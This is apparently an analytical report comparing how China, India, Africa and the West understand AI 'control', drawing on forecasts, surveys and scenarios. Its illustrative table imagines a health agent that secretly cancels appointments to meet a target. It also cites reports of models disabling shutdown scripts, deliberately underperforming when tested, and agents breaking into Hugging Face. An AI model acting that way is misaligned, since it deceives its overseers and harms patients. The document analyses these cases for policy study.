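Chinese readers could open the *AI 2027* website without a VPN, but the summaries they were most likely to see in the first few days left out the race between the United States and China. Within a day of its release, a Chinese technology outlet published an article headlined "Doomsday Timeline is Here!", which Sina Finance and the news site The Paper also carried. The article gave the dates on which AI would automate programming, reach AGI and start to consolidate power. It omitted everything about China, including the mid-2026 entry in which China's leaders decide to nationalise AI research.

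The cuts change the argument as well as the plot. In the original, each side takes risks with safety because it fears the other will win. Without the race, readers don't learn why nobody slowed down before AI took over, and they may think the problem is purely technical.

Other versions had similar gaps. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted the first 46 minutes of a long interview with two of the writers, stopping before the section on the race with China. A blogger on Tencent News kept the heading "China fully awakens" but joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule. The most faithful short retelling covered the theft of the American model and even Taiwan. Its author called it a science fiction article, and it had 24 views two weeks later.

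A discussion of the scenario on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views, and many commenters complained that it was biased against China. Some thought it was meant to influence American policy. Others dismissed it as "semi-science fiction", though one commenter took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well.

It isn't clear who made the cuts. Officials may have ordered them, or editors and bloggers may have censored themselves. Several posts gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, which suggests that the writers copied from one another. A few cautious editors could therefore have shaped much of the coverage.

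### Using scenarios

Scenarios can be useful even if none of them comes true. The British officials suggest that policy teams ask of each one, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" A retraining scheme that helps whether AI assists workers or replaces them is safer than one that helps in only one case. The African project also produced recommendations for policymakers and a timeline of steps from 2024 to 2035, according to SOIF's *Envisioning AI futures in Africa*.

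Planners can't tell from a set of scenarios which future they are heading for, so Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what would change the plan. For example, if AI came to automate more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise any scenario that assumed slow progress. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to estimate how the odds would change under different policies, since knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help a minister judge whether a proposed law would reduce that chance.

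### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasts give numerical predictions, which most scenarios don't. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes new predictions about AI roughly every month and is due to continue until 2028. Most of its questions have answers that people will eventually be able to check.

The panel's experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to represent the United States. It introduced the experts by profession, not by country, but their employers suggest where they are based. The leading AI companies it names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia.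 The ten policy organisations it lists as best represented are all American or British, and include RAND and Brookings.

Profession made little difference to the forecasts. The institute compared the four groups of experts with one another 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists, for example, were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. The panel has far too few members in China, India and Africa to show whether region matters more.

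LEAP's best-known result is easy to misread. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. The average expert expected 23 per cent to choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expected share differs from a probability because someone who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", and therefore that most won't, gives the same answer as someone who is only guessing.

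Some of the panel's other forecasts already look too cautious. Only 23 per cent of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Models had scored 94 per cent on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The typical expert also gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. In November 2026 AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. An early success doesn't make a 60 per cent forecast wrong, but experts who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction have good reason to bring their other dates forward.

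## What each community means by control

Chinese regulators, Indian ministers, African campaigners and Western safety researchers all want AI to stay under control, but they often have different failures in mind. The word covers at least four questions:

- Correction: can people change or stop a system?
- State control: can the government decide what it says and does?
- Sovereignty: can the country run it without foreign suppliers?
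- Participation: do the people it affects have a say in it?

A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A ministry might run a chatbot on domestic chips, for example, without asking the public what it should do or knowing how to fix its mistakes.

### How each region uses the word

The table gives one example from each region for each meaning of control. Most come from official documents, but the African examples of correction and participation come from researchers and volunteers.

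| Region | Correction | State control | Sovereignty | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Xi's call for AI to stay "under human control" | Political tests before a chatbot's release | Foreign supply cut-offs on the official list of risks | A bigger voice for developing countries |
| India | Circuit breakers for fast systems | Three hours to remove illegal deepfakes | Support for 20 Indian models | Incident database open to individuals |
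| Africa | ILINA's case for testing frontier models locally | The AU's proposed ethics board | "Sovereign" computing centres | Masakhane's volunteer language work |
| The West | British tests for self-replication | The EU's ban on social scoring | American plans to make more chips at home | EU employers' duty to tell workers about high-risk AI |

Not all of these examples are legally binding. A company can't legally launch a model in China until it has registered the model with the internet regulator and met the regulator's standards, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). One standard lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. The safety frameworks, where officials write most about loss of control, are only guidance. State control therefore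 dominates China's binding rules, although its leaders often talk about correction.

China's example of participation is the weakest in the table because it is about giving governments a say, not people such as patients or factory workers. In the November essay on 求是网, the *Qiushi* website, Qing Yuan complains that developing countries have little voice in setting global standards.

Indian officials spend much of their AI money on sovereignty, but their tightest deadline is for removing deepfakes, which is a form of state control. African governments talk mostly about sovereignty, while researchers and campaigners often add participation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* argues that governance has to deal with power and participation and cannot be reduced to checklists of risks.

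Western researchers who study frontier AI usually use "control" to mean correcting AI systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), uses the word the same way, and its chapter on control covers monitoring systems and intervening when they go wrong. European lawmakers include both correction and limits on use. The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar, but much of the Act concerns what companies may use AI for.

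American officials also practise state control, though few would describe it that way. The Action Plan told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", so someone in government has to decide what counts as bias.

### AI sovereignty

No country is completely sovereign in AI, because AI needs chips, electricity, data centres, models, data and trained staff. Even American companies depend on chip factories in Taiwan. Most countries can only choose which kinds of dependence to accept. A ministry that downloads a foreign open-weight model, which anybody can copy and run, can keep using it if relations with the supplier's government worsen, but it may not get the next version.

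Full independence can also be a poor goal. A hospital with two foreign suppliers and a tested way to switch between them may be safer than one with a single weak domestic model.

Control means something different to a country that sells AI. The Action Plan calls for exporting complete packages of American hardware, models and software to allies, partly so that they don't turn to rivals. If this works, those allies will depend on the United States in the way African ministers fear. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, 87 per cent of large models are in a few developed countries, so most governments are buyers.

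Sovereignty belongs to states, and citizens may gain nothing from it. A government that replaces an American surveillance system with its own becomes more independent, but the people it watches have no more say than before.

### *Anquan*, *kekong* and the intelligence explosion

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The AI safety framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, first raised loss of control in 2024. The *anquan* risks listed in its third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), include models that refuse instructions, models that produce unlawful content, and foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. An English speaker would probably call these AI safety, content moderation or censorship, and trade policy.

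*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators into English have to choose. In his July speech, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), has "How to ensure security", which suggests hackers or spies, although the Chinese could equally refer to an algorithm that harms a patient by mistake.

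Translating *anquan* as "safety" also hides part of its meaning. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* has "safety" in its English title, but its first principle is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a slogan Xi introduced in 2014 for relations between states. The Chinese title and slogan both use *anquan*, so readers can see that the framework places AI within national security, a link that is lost in English. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses "safety/security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which is accurate but leaves readers to work out which one the writer meant.

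*Kekong* means "controllable", and officials use it for three of the four meanings of control. It can describe a system that people can steer, a chatbot's output, or, in the phrase *zizhu kekong* (roughly "self-reliant and controllable"), technology that foreigners can't cut off. A July commentary on Qiushi's website (求是网) quotes Xi's demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" and argues that China must master the core technologies itself. *Kekong* doesn't imply that affected people should have a say.

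The Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong*, is also broader than the English one. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, Li Qiang writes that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. This was more than a year after the first framework warned of the danger. Li proposes that control is lost when a system doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. But he also includes terrorists learning from AI how to make nuclear or biological weapons, which Western researchers usually call misuse. Counts of "loss of control" in Chinese and English documents therefore aren't directly comparable.

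The two Chinese terms for "intelligence explosion" have different associations. The more literal one uses *baozha*, the word for a bomb exploding. Qing Yuan used *baofa*, which can describe a volcano or an epidemic but also a burst of energy, so it sounds less final. The committee avoids both in its third framework and writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" through recursive self-improvement, which might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. A search of Chinese documents for either term would miss this passage. Its wording is milder, but it makes a stronger claim than in 2025, when the drafters only declined to rule out a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

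### Ubuntu, Confucian and Indian accounts of AI ethics

Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist, argues in *From Rationality to Relationality* that the trouble with AI begins with a traditional Western view its developers relied on, in which rationality makes someone a person. Mhlambi instead proposes Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up as "a person is a person through other people". On this view, an automated decision can wrong people by damaging their relationships or shutting them out of the community. Ubuntu also affects how people should build AI. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) quotes Mhlambi as saying that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this is fine.

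University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes the most practical consequence, which concerns consent. Privacy law usually treats data as belonging to one person, who can agree to share it. But a woman who gives a company her DNA also reveals much about her sisters and children. If data is relational in this way, her consent is not enough, and the company may also need agreement from her family or community. Such a rule can work. The San peoples of South Africa published a research code in 2017 that asks scientists to seek the community's approval as well as each participant's.

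Critics question relying so heavily on Ubuntu. In *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argue that elites promoted it after apartheid, and that it suits small, close-knit communities better than modern societies. It is also odd to treat one philosophy as representative of a whole continent. And consensus can be unfair to a community's least powerful members. If village elders can agree to share everyone's medical records, a young woman may lose the protection of individual consent.

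Confucian writers also begin with relationships, but they put more weight on the duties of particular roles, such as parent, child or official. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong has proposed a Confucian ethics of technology based on harmony and personhood rather than mainly on rights. A medical AI designed around family duties might tell a patient's family about a cancer before telling the patient, as doctors in China have often done. A European hospital would normally treat that as a breach of confidence. But Chinese law does not simply follow Confucian tradition, since the country's privacy law generally requires the patient's own separate consent before a company uses health data.

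Confucian language is easier to find in official principles. In 2019 a Chinese government committee listed eight principles for AI, with "harmony and friendliness" first and *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable") among the others. It is hard to say what the harmony principle would require a developer to do differently.

Indian work on AI ethics has relied more on the constitution than on classical philosophy. NITI Aayog based its 2021 principles for responsible AI on "constitutional morality". Dharma, the duty that goes with a person's place in the world, seems similar to Confucian roles, but traditional writers also used it to justify caste. Sambasivan and her colleagues at Google, whose interviews showed how Western fairness tests can miss caste, instead called for giving oppressed communities more power over AI. Under their approach, a lender in India would have to check whether its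 model disadvantages people by caste.

These traditions therefore change some requirements, mainly whose consent developers need and which groups they should test for. None of them gives a reason to build a system that people cannot stop. People can also arrive at some of the same requirements without these traditions. For example, a European public health researcher who has never heard of Ubuntu might still consult a village before collecting its data.

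### A health service run from abroad

Suppose a health ministry pays a foreign company to answer patients' calls. The company's AI agent, which runs in a data centre abroad, gives advice, books appointments and orders medicines. The table shows which of five failures each kind of check would probably catch.

| Failure | Correction | State control | Sovereignty | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
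| The agent secretly cancels difficult appointments to meet a waiting-time target | Yes, if monitors can see its actions | No | No | Perhaps, through complaints |
| It recommends a medicine that is illegal in the country | Perhaps | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| The supplier's government bans exports of the service | No | No | Yes | No |
| Women who share a phone rarely get appointments | No | Only if the law covers it | No | Yes |
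| The ministry tells the agent to deny a cholera outbreak | No | No | No | Yes |

The secret cancellations show the limits of checking what an AI says, since every message to a patient could be polite, accurate and legal. In another 求是网 commentary, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the writer argues that even if every sentence an AI produces is safe, hundreds or thousands of small actions can add up to something its designers never imagined. Western alignment researchers have a similar worry, and the writer illustrates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the earth into paper clips.

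The export ban is the reverse case. The agent has obeyed everyone and the off switch works, but the wrong government controls the switch. A safety researcher who tested only whether people could stop the agent would pass it, even though the clinics had lost their service.

Even deciding who controls the agent is difficult. Li suggests using two tests that international law applies when a state backs an armed group. The state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and helps plan its actions. It has "effective control" if it ordered the particular act. Here the ministry meets the first test because it pays for the agent and plans its work, even though the foreign company trained the agent and runs it. Nobody meets the second test, because nobody ordered the cancellations.

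Fixing one failure can make another more likely. The ministry could protect itself from an export ban by running an open-weight model on its own servers. But as TC260 points out, people can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't repair every copy. Outsiders, though, struggle to check how a closed model's safeguards work. With an open model, the ministry would gain sovereignty, but its staff would have to notice the secret cancellations, and they may know less about AI than the company's engineers.

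The ability to stop the agent also depends on whether people can take over its work. If the ministry has dismissed the nurses who used to answer the phones, switching off the agent leaves patients with nobody to call. Officials may then keep a faulty system running because they have no alternative. A useful rule would require the ministry to run the service without AI for a day at regular intervals.

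The cholera case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that more state control always makes AI safer, because the government has the control it wanted. Patients and local nurses are the most likely to notice the problem, but they need somewhere to report it that the ministry does not run.

### Vocabulary or belief?

These communities may all want the same thing but use different words for it. One way to test this is to describe an event without using the word "control" and ask whether each community would call it a failure.

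Chinese and Western experts sometimes mean the same thing by control. The Chinese standards committee describes reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and others that did badly on purpose when they detected they were being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for similar behaviour. Self-improvement is another example. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports Zilan Qian's argument that China is further along in this area than many in the West realise, partly because its researchers describe it in different terms.

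At other times, Chinese and Western experts understand each other's terms and still disagree. They can fully agree on what a chatbot will do and how to make it do that, but disagree about whether it should. For example, when the China Media Project asked a Zhipu chatbot about Taiwan's move to democracy, it replied that "there is no such thing". In sample test questions for the Chinese standard, the safe answer treats that move as a threat to national unity. Most Western researchers would call the chatbot's reply a failure.

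The project also warns that Western researchers have imagined a convergence between Chinese and Western views. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took as evidence that they agreed with foreign developers about catastrophic risk. Ten of the 17 also helped draft the standard that puts socialist values first. That makes the pledge weaker evidence than Singer thought, but a company can censor its chatbot and still worry about losing control of it. The third framework, published more than a year after the project's article, calls for shared norms on catastrophic AI risks, which makes some convergence harder to deny.

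What people test may be better evidence of what they mean by control than the words they choose. ChinAI notes that in April 2024 a Chinese state research institute's safety benchmark tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The institute may have run other tests it didn't publish, but its published results don't suggest that loss of control was its main concern.

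A shared word can be as misleading as different ones. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the American government's name for AI, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change. Even if Beijing adopted the phrase too, that would not mean the two governments agreed on what to expect from AI.

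Qing Yuan's deeper explanation, that Americans and Europeans start from individual rights while developing countries seek to unite individual and public interests, is too simple. To protect the public, the EU restricts what individuals and companies may do with AI, and Chinese privacy law provides for individual consent. The Party's wish to decide what people read about Taiwan is a simpler explanation for the Taiwan example.

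The confusion affects surveys as well as diplomacy. When asked in a survey how "controllable" AI is, an American researcher may think of a model that resists shutdown, while a Chinese official may think of imported chips. A safer question would be how likely it is that, by a given year, a model will keep running after its operators try to stop it.

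## Why expectations differ between regions

Different meanings of "control" account for some of the disagreement between regions, but not all of it. In three surveys, researchers educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those educated in North America, even though the question did not mention control. An explanation also has to account for why, in 2023, the Asian-educated researchers were more hopeful about the long run yet gave a higher median chance of human extinction or something comparably bad.

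Expectations may differ between regions for at least five reasons. Experts may share the mood of their society, or judge AI by their country's position in the AI economy. They may also know the arguments about safety to different degrees, face different government limits on what they can say, or come from countries where earlier technologies had different effects.

### The mood of a country

If experts take their outlook from the people around them, researchers from countries where the public is hopeful about AI would expect more good from it and be less afraid that it will kill everyone.

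Public expectations of AI differ between countries, and did so before ChatGPT. The 2019 World Risk Poll asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. In China, 9 per cent of people expected mostly harm, compared with 43 per cent in Europe and 47 per cent in North America, according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020).

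China was still among the most enthusiastic countries in the 2025 AI Monitor, an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Overall, 59 per cent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 per cent said the products made them nervous. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's HAI institute, notes that people in China and Indonesia were the most excited, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points in a year, more than in any other country surveyed.

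Pew Research Center left China out of its 2025 survey of 25 countries, but interviewed people face to face in India and three African countries. The table gives some results from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
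| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 12% |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 30% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |

Germans were about as concerned about AI as South Africans were, and far less concerned than Americans. There is therefore no single Western public attitude for Western experts to share.

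Experts can also differ greatly from the public in their own country. In Pew's 2024 surveys, the share who were more excited than concerned about AI was 36 points higher among American AI experts than among American adults. That is wider than the gap between any two countries in the 2025 survey, where the excited share ranged from 9 per cent in Canada to 29 per cent in Israel. Experts' views could still vary between countries in the same way as the public's if, for example, the gap between experts and the public is as large in India as in the United States. Pew's results can't show whether it is, because Pew surveyed experts only in the United States.

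The closest thing to a Chinese test is an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua, two of China's best universities. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report that 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. When asked whether it could threaten the human race, 17 per cent agreed and 64 per cent disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

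American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so that ranking isn't peculiarly Chinese. The students even seemed more worried than Americans about AI's effects on their everyday lives. About half of them worried little or not at all, compared with 72 per cent of American adults.

Students like these often become AI researchers, so it is surprising that Asian-educated researchers gave extinction a higher median probability than Western researchers did. Both results can be right, because a ranking doesn't show how likely people think each danger is. The Asian-educated group also included Indians, Koreans and people who had lived in California for years. National mood might explain why this group expects more good from AI, but it would also lead us to expect a lower estimate for extinction than the Western one.

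### Builders, buyers and the left out

Experts' worries about AI are likely to depend partly on their country's position in the AI economy. Experts in countries that build frontier models are likely to worry about controlling those models and about rivals, while experts in countries that buy AI are more likely to worry about its price and about depending on foreign suppliers. Where people label data for foreign companies, experts probably worry about those workers' pay, and where people have no electricity, they probably worry that those people will be excluded from AI.

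This matches official priorities well. African governments talk about missing out and foreign ownership, Indian officials about the future of the technology services industry, and American officials about China. It also helps explain why frontier companies and universities in the same country disagree about self-improving AI.

The public tends to be more pessimistic about AI in richer countries. In Ipsos polling, every country with a GDP per head below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?*. A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries found a similar pattern. One possible reason is that people in poorer countries see AI as a way to make up for missing skills, while workers in richer countries fear that it will replace them. Another is that generative AI automates service work, which is more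 common in rich countries. If so, Indians should be more anxious than their country's income suggests, because millions of them work in technology services and call centres. The jump in Indian nervousness is consistent with this, though one year's change is weak evidence.

Expectations also vary with people's jobs. In the 2019 poll, more than 40 per cent of construction, manufacturing and service workers thought AI would be mostly harmful, while 47 per cent of business and government executives thought it would be mostly helpful.

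But some places don't fit this pattern. In 2019, 49 per cent of people in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm from AI, the highest share of any region, although most of the region has middling incomes and imports its AI. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but its public is among the most worried, perhaps because Americans don't expect to share in the companies' profits. China also builds frontier models, but Chinese executives say much less about losing control of them than American executives do.

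This explanation also accounts for experts' worries better than for the dates they predict. Owning a data centre is no reason to expect machines to match people by 2035 rather than 2050. But an engineer who has used an unreleased model may have inside information about timing that a professor lacks.

### Familiarity with safety arguments

Experts who dismiss catastrophic risk may do so because they don't know the arguments for it. If so, regional differences should shrink when researchers compare people who know the same arguments.

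Field (2025) tested the link among individuals in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

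Field found two worldviews. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

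Respondents who knew the safety literature were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Even if familiarity caused the whole effect, a respondent one standard deviation more familiar than average would rate that belief only about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale.

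Some of that link may come from who took part. Field's sample included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. The causation may also run the other way, because people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it.

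Field's experiment is better evidence about cause because he randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on respondents' beliefs. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor guide to the effect of years of thinking about a subject.

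Experts can also reach this conclusion without being familiar with the technical terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, yet 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many respondents to a poll described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* also said they feared that AI would take control, though probably few of them had read much alignment research.

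Field published no results by region, but in AI Impacts' survey Western-educated researchers gave lower estimates of extinction risk than researchers educated elsewhere. One would expect the opposite if familiarity with the AI safety literature were the main cause of regional differences, because most of that literature is in English and many of the organisations that produce it are in the United States and Britain.

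General awareness of AI doesn't explain much either. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53 per cent of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI and 28 per cent were mainly concerned about it, while in Brazil the figures were 22 and 48 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, but was still 52 per cent in June 2026, after three more years of hearing about AI and using it.

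### What people can say in public

If government pressure explains why Chinese experts rarely warn that AI could cause human extinction, they should be more worried in private than in public. The gap between their private and public views should be widest on political subjects, and their public statements should change when the government's position does.

Some evidence supports this. The anonymous estimates of Asian-educated researchers are more pessimistic than most public statements by Chinese executives. But many of those researchers live abroad, and executives everywhere have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. It is too early to say whether Chinese scientists will speak more freely now that *Qiushi* has printed a warning about human survival.

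The student survey offers a partial check. The students answered anonymously but gave their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the security services may have affected the answers, and they consider two questions political, one about cooperation with the United States and one about whether the government should regulate AI. Eighty-five per cent of the students wanted regulation, the answer the government would prefer. But in a 2022 poll 82 per cent of American adults also supported regulating AI, so the Chinese figure can be explained without fear.

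The students' ranking of AI risks is hard to reconcile with heavy self-censorship. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-place votes, at 27 per cent. China's government runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, and students nervous about criticising it could have chosen another risk, such as misinformation.

A public can be relaxed about AI without Chinese-style censorship. Indians were among the least concerned in Pew's survey, even though the country's press and researchers openly criticise the government's AI policy.

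Governments can also influence what experts think by funding their work. If Beijing pays thousands of engineers to put AI into factories, they will work on problems like faulty sensors rather than superintelligence, and may sincerely come to think those problems matter more. Funding seems likely to influence most working engineers more than censorship does, but the surveys can't show this because they include no question about who funds respondents' work.

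### Memories of growth

A researcher who grew up in a Chinese city in the 1990s saw mobile phones, fast trains and payment apps arrive while wages rose. One who grew up in Ohio may associate automation with closed factories. If such memories shape expectations, people from places that grew quickly should be more hopeful about AI. They might also expect it sooner, because they have seen how much can change in 20 years. This could explain why researchers educated in Asia are more hopeful about AI and also predict earlier dates for it.

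Some polling evidence fits the idea that rapid economic growth makes people more optimistic about AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Singaporeans are among the most optimistic, although their country's high income alone would suggest pessimism, and many of them remember when it was poor. South Korea also grew very quickly, and only 16 per cent of its adults were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, the lowest share in Pew's survey.

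South Koreans are less hopeful about jobs, though. In Pew's 2026 survey, roughly seven in ten or more expected AI to cost jobs over the next two decades, as did similar shares of Americans and Australians, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Nigeria also complicates the link between economic growth and optimism about AI. Its income per head has stagnated for a decade, but Nigerians were half as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned about AI.

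In India, Indonesia and Malaysia, adults under 35 fear for jobs more than older adults do. This would make sense if living through rapid growth makes people less worried about AI, since older people in these countries remember more of the change. But the same age gap exists in Canada and France, which have not had rapid growth for decades, so the reason may be that young people everywhere have more of their careers ahead of them.

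### Translation, response style and sampling

Some apparent differences in belief may come from the polls themselves. In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys of 37 countries each, less than a week apart. Pew found more concern than excitement about AI in most places, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents Pew's pessimistic main result. By contrast, Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of its 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

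Question wording probably explains much of the contrast. Pew asks people whether they are more concerned, more excited or equally both. Before writing its questions, Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, and found that many resisted choosing between hope and worry. One Indian woman described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) explains that Gallup therefore asked separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. Someone who is both happy and worried can answer yes to both Gallup questions but falls into Pew's "equally both" category. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also notes high levels of worry in Western countries, so this regional pattern appears with both methods.

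The people interviewed also understood "AI" in different ways. Most thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup named particular tools and uses, with examples suited to each country.

Sampling creates larger errors. Polls in China and India often recruit people online, who tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. For a poll commissioned by Google in 2025, Ipsos (2026) recruited about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa, from online panels and by "river sampling", which finds people while they are browsing the web. In a University of Melbourne survey, also online, more than 80 per cent of Nigerian employees said they regularly used AI at work. But when Pew interviewed Nigerian adults face to face, 17 per cent had heard a lot about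 AI and 32 per cent had heard nothing at all. Not all adults are employees, but the Melbourne sample was clearly unrepresentative of Nigeria.

About a quarter of Indians surveyed gave none of the three answers in Pew's table, so the Indian figures add up to only 74 per cent. Among those who did answer, about 26 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with 19 per cent of all Indian respondents. That is still half the American share, so missing answers explain only a little of the gap between the two countries.

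Differences caused by translation are harder to correct. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI". "Transformative" suggests AI that changes society, while "frontier" suggests the best AI available now, so a student could reasonably fear one and not the other. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. This might have raised the share of students who agreed that AI would do more good than harm, which was 80 per cent, but it can't fully explain that result, because most of the same students disagreed that AI threatened the human race.

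A good study could separate these problems from real differences:

- **Translation:** give bilingual researchers the Chinese or the English questionnaire at random. Any average difference between the two groups beyond chance comes from the language.
- **Response style:** ask everyone to rate the same short story, such as one about a model that ignores a shutdown command once in a thousand tests. If Indians call it "slightly worrying" and Germans "very worrying", the two groups may be using the scale differently, and researchers can adjust their other answers.
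- **Sampling:** draw names from the staff lists of companies, universities and ministries, and follow up the people who don't reply.

Researchers can measure self-censorship with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is developing AI too fast". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody can tell who they are. If only 15 per cent admit it when asked directly, another 25 per cent are probably hiding their view. The method needs many respondents. With the 1,028 students split into two halves, the estimate could easily be ten points out.

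The same survey could test the five explanations if it recorded where people studied, where they work and what they have read. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|
| National mood | Experts are most hopeful in the countries where the public is |
| Position in the AI economy | Company researchers in Beijing and San Francisco resemble each other more than they resemble academics at home |
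| Familiarity with safety arguments | Regional gaps shrink among people who know the same arguments |
| Limits on speech | Researchers in China report more worry when nobody can trace their answers |
| Memories of growth | Within China, researchers from the fastest-growing provinces are the most hopeful |

Comparing Chinese provinces would be especially useful because their people share a government and a written language, which removes two of the rival explanations.

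### Which explanations survive

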